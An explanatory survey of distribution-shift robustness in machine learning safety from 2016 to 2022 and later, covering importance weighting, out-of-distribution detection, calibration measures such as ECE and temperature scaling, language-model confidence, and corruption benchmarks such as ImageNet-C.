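# Robustness to distributional shift as a strand of machine learning safety, 2016 to 2022

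## What distribution shift is and why it became a safety problem

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. For example, a spam filter trained on old email has to sort new email from senders who have changed their habits, and a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings may receive a call from a noisy street. Nearly every deployed system faces some version of this problem. Statisticians had studied it long before 2016, when a group of machine learning researchers began to treat it as a safety problem, arguing that a model can fail on unfamiliar data without giving any sign of it.

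Much of their work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier outputs "cat", and the probability of that class, 67%, is called its confidence. Softmax leaves no probability for "none of these", so the three probabilities for a photograph of a truck would also sum to one.

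Training data come from a distribution p0, and the data a model receives in use come from a distribution p*. An input is in-distribution if it comes from p0 and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Engineers normally test a model on examples held back from the training data, which measures its performance on p0 but not necessarily on p*.

### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that arises from the poor design of a real system. In some of these problems, the designer has specified the wrong objective. In another, distribution shift, the objective may be correct, but the system does damage because it had too little training data, the data were badly chosen, or the model was too simple.

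"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. In one case, the robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, then uses them in an office. In another, it encounters a pet in the office, which it has never seen before, and tries to wash it with soap. The paper also includes a real case, in which some of its authors trained speech recognizers on clean speech and found that the systems got noisy speech wrong with high confidence.

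A model's high confidence in its wrong answers turns a loss of accuracy into a safety problem. If a hospital sends only low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor for review, no doctor will check a wrong diagnosis made with 99% confidence. A program that manages a power grid might wrongly infer, with high confidence, that a region lacks electricity, and overload the grid by sending more. Safeguards that rely on trained models can fail in the same way. If a robot uses a trained vision model to check that its route is clear, the model can wrongly report a clear route in an unfamiliar scene, and no alarm sounds. Amodei and colleagues described such failures as silent.

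They therefore wanted a model trained on p0 and used on p* to often perform well on p*, and to know when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. "Know" here need only mean that some measurable signal, such as low confidence, accompanies the errors. The second requirement matters so much because engineers usually have many labeled examples (inputs paired with their correct answers) during training but few or none in use, so they cannot count the mistakes as they happen.

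Amodei and colleagues had less to offer on what a system should do once it notices a shift. The natural step is to ask a human, but when the output has many parts it may be unclear which question to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. For urgent cases they pointed to methods such as reachability analysis, which lets a system pursue its task only while a known conservative policy could still bring it back to safety. As far as they knew, nobody had yet combined such methods with a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A system that can act could also move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, try a risky chemical reaction under controlled conditions, or practice on accented speech before it has to rely on understanding it. They regarded all this as mostly unexplored.

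They also observed that most machine learning systems come with an unstated guarantee of good performance only if p0 and p* are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds, so any useful guarantee must rely on a weaker condition.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The best-known weaker condition is covariate shift, in which the inputs x change but the relation between an input and its correct answer y does not. In symbols, p0(y|x) = p*(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) credits the term to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a page of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then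 has to do it in cartoons. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, considers a ban on smoking in public places, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer that goes with a given smoking habit.

If covariate shift holds, engineers can estimate a model's error on p* without a single label from p*. The method is importance weighting: each labeled example from p0 counts p*(x)/p0(x) times, so an input that is three times as common in use as in training counts three times. An average over data from p0 already contains the factor p0(x), and the weight cancels it:

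Σ p0(x) · (p*(x)/p0(x)) · error(x) = Σ p*(x) · error(x)

Here error(x) is the model's error rate on input x. The covariate shift assumption lets the same error(x) appear on both sides.

Suppose that a model meets two groups of inputs, A and B, and errs much more often on B.

| | Group A | Group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 20% | |
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
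| Share of data in use | 10% | 90% | 18.2% |
| Importance weight | 1/9 | 9 | |

The average error rises from 3.8% to 18.2% only because B has become common. The model and its error rate on each group are unchanged. The weights are the ratios of new to old shares, 10/90 for A and 90/10 for B. Applying them to labeled data from p0 gives 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 20% = 0.2% + 18% = 18.2%.

Sugiyama and colleagues proved that this weighting gives an almost unbiased estimate for any model and any measure of error, provided the weights are known and finite. They also tested it on a small problem, fitting a straight line to a curve, using 150 training points that lay mostly to one side of the test points. They used validation to choose how strongly to weight the examples during fitting. Over 1,000 repetitions, choices made with ordinary validation on data from p0 had an average test error of 0.356.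 Choices made with weighted validation averaged 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best available choice.

### Where the method breaks down

If group B makes up only 0.1% of the training distribution but still 90% of the inputs in use, its weight becomes 900. A sample of 10,000 labeled examples then contains about ten from B, and one mistake among them moves the estimated error by nine percentage points, compared with 0.09 points in the original example, which had 1,000 examples from B. If B is missing from training, no weight can correct the estimate. The sum then covers only group A and comes to 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2%, while the true error is still 18.2%. Rescaling the weights to average one would raise the estimate only to 2%. The method requires every kind of input in p* to also occur in p0, and Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless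 the two distributions are close. The method is therefore weakest on inputs that training hardly covered, which are the ones a safety engineer would worry about most.

Engineers can also use the weights to retrain a model for p*, but this raises a difficulty with large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects a deep network early in training but that the effect fades with further training, so long as the network can separate the classes in its training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) later found the same with small image classifiers. Storkey's chapter suggests a possible reason. Weights help a model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because they determine where it is most accurate. A network that fits every training example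 doesn't have to give up accuracy on some examples to gain it on others.

A more basic problem is that engineers cannot check the covariate shift assumption with the data they normally have. In the original example, suppose there are only two possible answers and 90% of the unlabeled inputs seen in use now belong to group B. The weighted estimate of the error is 18.2%. But if the correct answers in group B have also reversed, the model is now wrong on 80% of that group and the true error is 72.2%, while the unlabeled inputs look exactly the same. Amodei and colleagues called the assumption very strong and also untestable, and were more troubled that it was untestable, since this can lead to silent failure. They discussed other assumptions, such as class proportions changing while each class keeps its appearance (now usually called label shift), and thought these easier to test in general.

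Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing p0 completely, and exactly how often each input occurs under p*, is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on p*. This also requires an assumption strong enough to fix the relation between inputs and answers under p*. In their example, the inputs of two classes follow two overlapping bell curves, and the proportions in which the curves are mixed change between training and use. Covariate shift and label shift could each explain that change, but they imply different error rates for every classifier, and the inputs are not enough to tell which shift occurred.

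Estimates from unlabeled data can still be useful, and Garg and colleagues proposed a method for making them. They choose a confidence threshold such that, on labeled data from p0, the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. The predicted error on p* is then the share of unlabeled inputs from p* that fall below the same threshold. Across a range of image and text datasets, these predictions were two to four times closer to the true error than those of earlier methods. However, Garg and colleagues' own proof implies that the method must fail on some shifts.

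Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied classifiers that return a set of plausible answers, where the set must contain the right answer for, say, 90% of the examples in every class. If the shift can take any form, even unlimited unlabeled inputs from p* cannot determine the cutoffs for including an answer in the set. Setting them requires labeled examples from p*, and halving the tolerated error in the cutoffs quadruples the number needed per class. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 90% confidence in the result, their procedure needs at least 51 labeled examples of a class before it can leave that class out of a set. Han and colleagues do not rule out guarantees without labels where some known assumption links p0 to p*.

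### Accuracy, detection and calibration

Researchers came to split the two demands of 2016 into three questions. The first is whether a model stays accurate on p*, which they measure by counting errors on a labeled test set from the new distribution. The second is whether the model can detect unfamiliar inputs. OOD detection gives every input a score so that engineers can flag those unlike the training data; Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's 2016 detector used the classifier's confidence as the score. The third is whether the model is calibrated, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

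Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. A classifier trained only on photographs may still label a cartoon cat correctly. Flagging the cartoon as out-of-distribution would then be correct, but unnecessary as a warning of an error. A speech recognizer that gets 60% of noisy words right and assigns 60% confidence to every word is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which words need checking. A shift can also ruin calibration. If the model in the table above assigned 96.2% confidence to every answer, it would be calibrated on p0 but overconfident by 14.4 percentage points on p*.

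All three questions differ from resistance to adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, distinguish the two as unpredictable accidents and deliberate deception. Research on attacks has mostly studied small, mathematically bounded changes to an input. Under distribution shift, inputs are not usually chosen to make the model fail, so the average error over p* is a sensible measure. An attacker can search for the one input in a million that works, so a low average error offers little protection against attacks. The two problems overlap when spammers rewrite their messages in response to a filter and so cause a shift on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that systems built to withstand worst-case attacks might also cope better with rare accidents.

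### The strand and its neighbors

Very little of the mathematics was new in 2016. The collection that contains Storkey's chapter grew out of a 2006 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and already sorted shifts by cause. Besides covariate shift, Storkey described changes in the frequency of the answers, samples distorted by an unknown selection process, and changes in how people measure the inputs, among others. Detection has an even longer history. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace interest in anomalies to a definition from 1969, and complain that several fields have since worked on nearly the same problem in isolation. Safety researchers mainly added an emphasis on failures that nobody notices.

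The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from very capable AI, reached the same problem from a different direction in its own 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how a system could detect that its training data leave the right answer open, and query the user only when necessary. They called this inductive ambiguity identification and illustrated it with a well-known parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well until researchers found that it had learned to measure brightness, because every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognize that such data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask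 the user about that case.

The closest approach was "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which other researchers had introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit the data so far and answers only when they agree. In the parable, "Soviet means a Soviet type of tank" and "Soviet means a bright picture" both fit. They disagree about a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the learner declines to answer and a person supplies the label, which eliminates one of the two. In the simplest case, with a finite list and error-free labels, every question removes at least one hypothesis, so the number of questions cannot exceed the length of the list. The guarantee depends on the list containing a correct hypothesis, and efficient methods existed only for lists far simpler than the set of functions a neural network can represent.

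Taylor and colleagues wrote that the underlying technical challenge was the same as in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their standard was stricter because they had in mind systems for which a single error could have very serious consequences. Their scope was also wider, since they included cases where the training data do not determine what the system should be trying to achieve. Amodei and colleagues had placed those cases under a different problem.

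The 2021 roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, divides machine learning safety differently again, into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes staying accurate in unusual conditions. Monitoring includes detecting anomalies and calibrating confidence, because both help human operators decide when to step in. Alignment concerns the objectives that a system pursues. One item under robustness does not fit neatly into this division. Hendrycks and colleagues call for work on "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card books one to the wrong city. Alignment researchers came to study a closely related failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal.

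## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibrating confidence

### Confidence as a detector

A classifier's simplest warning signal is its own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well that signal works in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their detector flags an input if the classifier's confidence, which they called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a threshold. It needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar data. They used the same score to detect both inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs from another distribution.

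A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.80 and 0.50. The familiar input has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

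The detector did well when the unfamiliar data looked very different from the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, it separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. Results were much worse for a network trained on Wall Street Journal newswire to label parts of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the weblogs they tested it on were unusually close to the training data. The network's average confidence on words from these weblogs was 93%, and AUROC was only 61%. For tweets, which differ more from newswire, AUROC was 80%.

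In another test, they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its mean confidence was 91%. MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because the classifier was usually more confident on real digits. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling every confidence to between 0.90 and 1.00 while keeping the order would leave AUROC unchanged but make the scores useless as probabilities. A detector can therefore work well with a badly calibrated classifier, as long as nobody treats its scores as probabilities.

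### Training on outliers

MSP works only if the classifier happens to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to behave that way. Their method adds a second term to the training loss:

average of −log f_y(x) over training data + λ · average of H(U; f(x′)) over outliers

Here f_y(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y, and H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's output on an outlier x′. The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the correct class gains probability. The second is smallest when all classes get equal probability, which for ten classes means a confidence of 10%. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

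For CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from it. They also kept the training outliers separate from the test anomalies and did not tune the method to the test anomalies. Otherwise, the classifier might have done well only because it had learned what those particular anomalies look like.

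They then set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of the test anomalies, and counted false alarms on familiar images. The false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, but only from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Even a rate of 9.5% can be impractical when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

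The benefit depended on the variety of the outliers. Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, while 50,000 varied images from the web worked almost as well as a much larger sample. Noisy copies of the training images did not work as outliers because the network memorized the noise pattern. But the outliers did not have to resemble the test anomalies: a classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers.

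Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, had already reported large gains without retraining. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large number, 1,000 in their leading example, before applying softmax. The probabilities then lie close together, and the score depends mainly on how far the largest logit exceeds the average one. ODIN also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them.

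With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of unfamiliar images that were also accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The 34.7% is a rate of missed anomalies, so it is not comparable with the 34.9% above, which is a rate of false alarms. But Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each source of anomalies, using 1,000 images from that source. An engineer who doesn't know which anomalies the system will encounter has no such images. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered the two sets of results not directly comparable.

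### The failure of density models

Unlike a classifier, which learns only what separates its classes, a density model learns how likely each input is under the training distribution. Researchers therefore widely expected density models to give unfamiliar inputs a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that a density model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than its training images. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. The training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average difference in log-likelihood was about 3,000 bits per image.

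Two other kinds of density model, when trained on CIFAR-10, also rated images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem in another density model, PixelCNN++. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than random guessing. Outlier Exposure raised this to 75.8%, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers still wrongly flagged 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

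### What the detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the scores cannot repair these methods. MSP measures doubt about which known class is correct, which can be high for familiar inputs and absent for unfamiliar ones.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence can misjudge both familiar and unfamiliar images. This happened with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so confidence on them is low even though they come from the training distribution. Detectors separated these from out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%, where 50% is chance. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. With the threshold set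 to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and similar methods missed over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks.

Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and they fail for a related reason. A network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't have to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on pictures of dogs, a feature-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. Larger networks with more varied training data did better. Even for the largest network they tested, a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, and no detector that uses only those features could be expected to do better.

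Their argument also covers density models. How rare an input is under the training distribution is not enough to determine whether it came from a different distribution. In their example, the training data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the foreign data follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives a training point at −2 and a foreign point at 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left of all the data, gives lower likelihood to points further right and has an AUROC of 92%.

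Li and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ so that accuracy hardly changed, but they had checked this on familiar data.

Of the two kinds of error that Li and colleagues describe, the more serious for safety is a confident answer about an object from none of the training classes. This is the silent failure that worried Amodei and colleagues in 2016, and MSP often fails to detect it. Flagging an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution also counts as a mistake in OOD detection, but a person may still want to check that photograph.

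### Measuring calibration

Ranking is enough for deciding which inputs to check first, but deciding whether a diagnosis made with 90% confidence is safe to act on requires calibration, meaning that 90% of such diagnoses are right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), a measure from 2015. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions, n_m, in each bin m:

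ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 65% confidence. If 85% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 75% of the second group had been right, the classifier would be underconfident there by ten points, and ECE would be 10%. If all 100 predictions were then put in a single bin, the two groups' errors would mostly cancel. Average confidence would be 83% and accuracy 81%, so ECE would be only 2%.

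*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) attributes contradictory findings about the same calibration method partly to this sensitivity. It proposes comparing methods by proper scoring rules, under which stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The Brier score also gets worse if a correction makes the classifier less able to tell the classes apart, which ECE does not always reflect.

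### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. LeNet, a much older five-layer network, was less accurate but better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.85%. Calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests a possible reason for overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% during this phase while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

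Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number, the temperature T. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers in labeled held-out data most probable overall. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 7.39/10.04, or 0.74. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same.

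For the 110-layer ResNet, this single number cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, lets every logit affect every other and has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised ECE to 25.49%.

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data and the deployment data come from the same distribution, and later tests found that its benefit can disappear under shift. It can also go wrong without shift. Mattei and Loureiro point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that if a classifier makes no mistakes on a small held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below one, so that scaling can never increase confidence.

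Calibration is also harder when people disagree about the right answer. If 60 of 100 people think that one sentence implies another, a dataset usually records only the majority answer, and a temperature fitted to such labels leaves the model too confident. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared this method with fitting the temperature to the full spread of people's answers. The change improved the Brier score by only 0.003 on average for photographs, but by 0.079 for pairs of sentences. The language models were small, and in half of the sentence tests they chose the correct answer out of three only about half the time, so the size of the effect may be different for better models.

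More flexible calibration methods have improved since 2017. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) constrained the extra parameters to prevent overfitting and reported substantial gains over earlier methods of this type, including temperature scaling. In the nearly 2,000 experiments in *CalArena*, methods designed for many classes performed better when there were many classes, and smooth corrections performed better than ones that sort predictions into bins.

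### Network size and calibration

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest, including Vision Transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated, even before temperature scaling. This contradicted the impression left by the work of Guo and colleagues that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became more accurate.

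Within most families, larger networks had slightly higher calibration error on familiar data, but they also made fewer mistakes. Under distribution shift, larger networks were instead better calibrated. Size could not explain the differences between families, because at the same accuracy Vision Transformers were better calibrated than a family of ResNets called BiT. The amount of training data did not explain them either. When Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT network pretrained on between 1.3 million and 300 million images, ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspected that architecture matters more. The 2017 finding was therefore correct about the networks of its time but did not hold as a general rule about size.

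### Language models

A language model's confidence in an answer is hard to define because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. It then took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on question answering. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did letting the model reason step by step before it answered.

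Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a theory they proved in part. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower its training loss. Training should make such an easy improvement if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning makes that prediction hard because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet produced.

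Users more often ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline of random guessing with suitably low confidence. More reasoning generally helped, which does not necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because they measured a different kind of confidence and a Brier score can improve just because a model gets more answers right.

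A model's confidence can be far too high on hard problems and still help rank them by how likely the model is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry, then let it try. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). ECE was 51.3%, but AUROC was 71.4%. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. As with the digit classifier and the random noise, the order of the scores was more reliable than their values. Nine successes are few, though, and the test may exaggerate the model's usual overconfidence, because the model itself had picked the problems as ones it had at least an even chance of solving.

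A model's more confident answers are not always more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either no useful guide to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong.

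## How accuracy and confidence hold up under shift

The cheapest way to get labeled examples from a new distribution is to damage pictures whose labels are already known.

### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies each of 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions include random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and JPEG compression.

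Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training networks on these corruptions. In earlier experiments, training on one kind of blur had not made a network good at handling other kinds, so a network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it was. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning that do not count toward the score.

Some corruptions do far more damage than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, misclassified 56.5% of images on average after changes in brightness and 88.6% after the addition of Gaussian noise. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

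CE(c) = 100 × Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the overall score, and lower is better. A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds to those the network already makes on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = 100 × Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The two can disagree, as an invented example with a single severity shows.

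| | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Newer model | 20% | 60% | 60/80 = 75 | 40/40 = 100 |

In the example, the newer model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images only because it makes fewer on clean ones. Corruption lowers both models' accuracy by 40 percentage points, from 60% to 20% for the baseline and from 80% to 40% for the newer model. The relative measure somewhat penalizes accurate models, though, because they have more accuracy to lose. The newer model retains half of its original accuracy, while the baseline retains a third.

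ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an average corruption error of 76.7 but an average relative corruption error of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. ResNet-50's relative error varied widely by type of corruption, however. It was only 62 for brightness, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image.

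Some other networks did improve on both measures.

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy alone cannot explain its advantage. Within the DenseNet and ResNeXt families, the larger network was also more robust.

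Training data mattered too. Adding images redrawn in the style of paintings, which discourages a network from relying on texture, lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. Denoising images before classification raised it to 82.1, because the denoising blurred fine detail even in pictures that had no noise.

### Confidence on shifted data

A loss of accuracy is less dangerous if confidence falls along with it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether it does. They started from an ordinary network that reports its softmax confidence and compared several ways of improving on it:

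- Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out data from the training distribution.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network instead of a single value, and averages predictions over samples from those ranges.
- Deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several networks, here ten. Each network trains on the full dataset but starts from different random weights.

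An ensemble becomes less confident when its members disagree. Suppose three of five networks give "cat" a probability of 90% for a blurred picture, and the other two predict "dog" and give "cat" only 5%. The average for "cat" is (3 × 90% + 2 × 5%) / 5 = 56%, so the ensemble has low confidence even though each member was confident.

For images, Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted handwritten digits from MNIST, and applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For text, they trained a classifier on newsgroup posts about ten topics and tested it on posts about ten others. For advertising, they used data from a contest to predict whether users would click on an ad. They replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

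With every method tested, accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores both got worse as the shift increased. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percent. For each dataset, the first figure is the median over all shifted versions and the second is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
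| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data and under small shifts, but its expected calibration error rose sharply as the shift grew. It corrects only for the overconfidence found in the held-out data, and a network can become more overconfident under shift. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction.

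Deep ensembles did best on most measures and datasets, including the newsgroup posts, where they were the only method that was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar topics. On the advertising data, dropout had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ensembles, and a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random.

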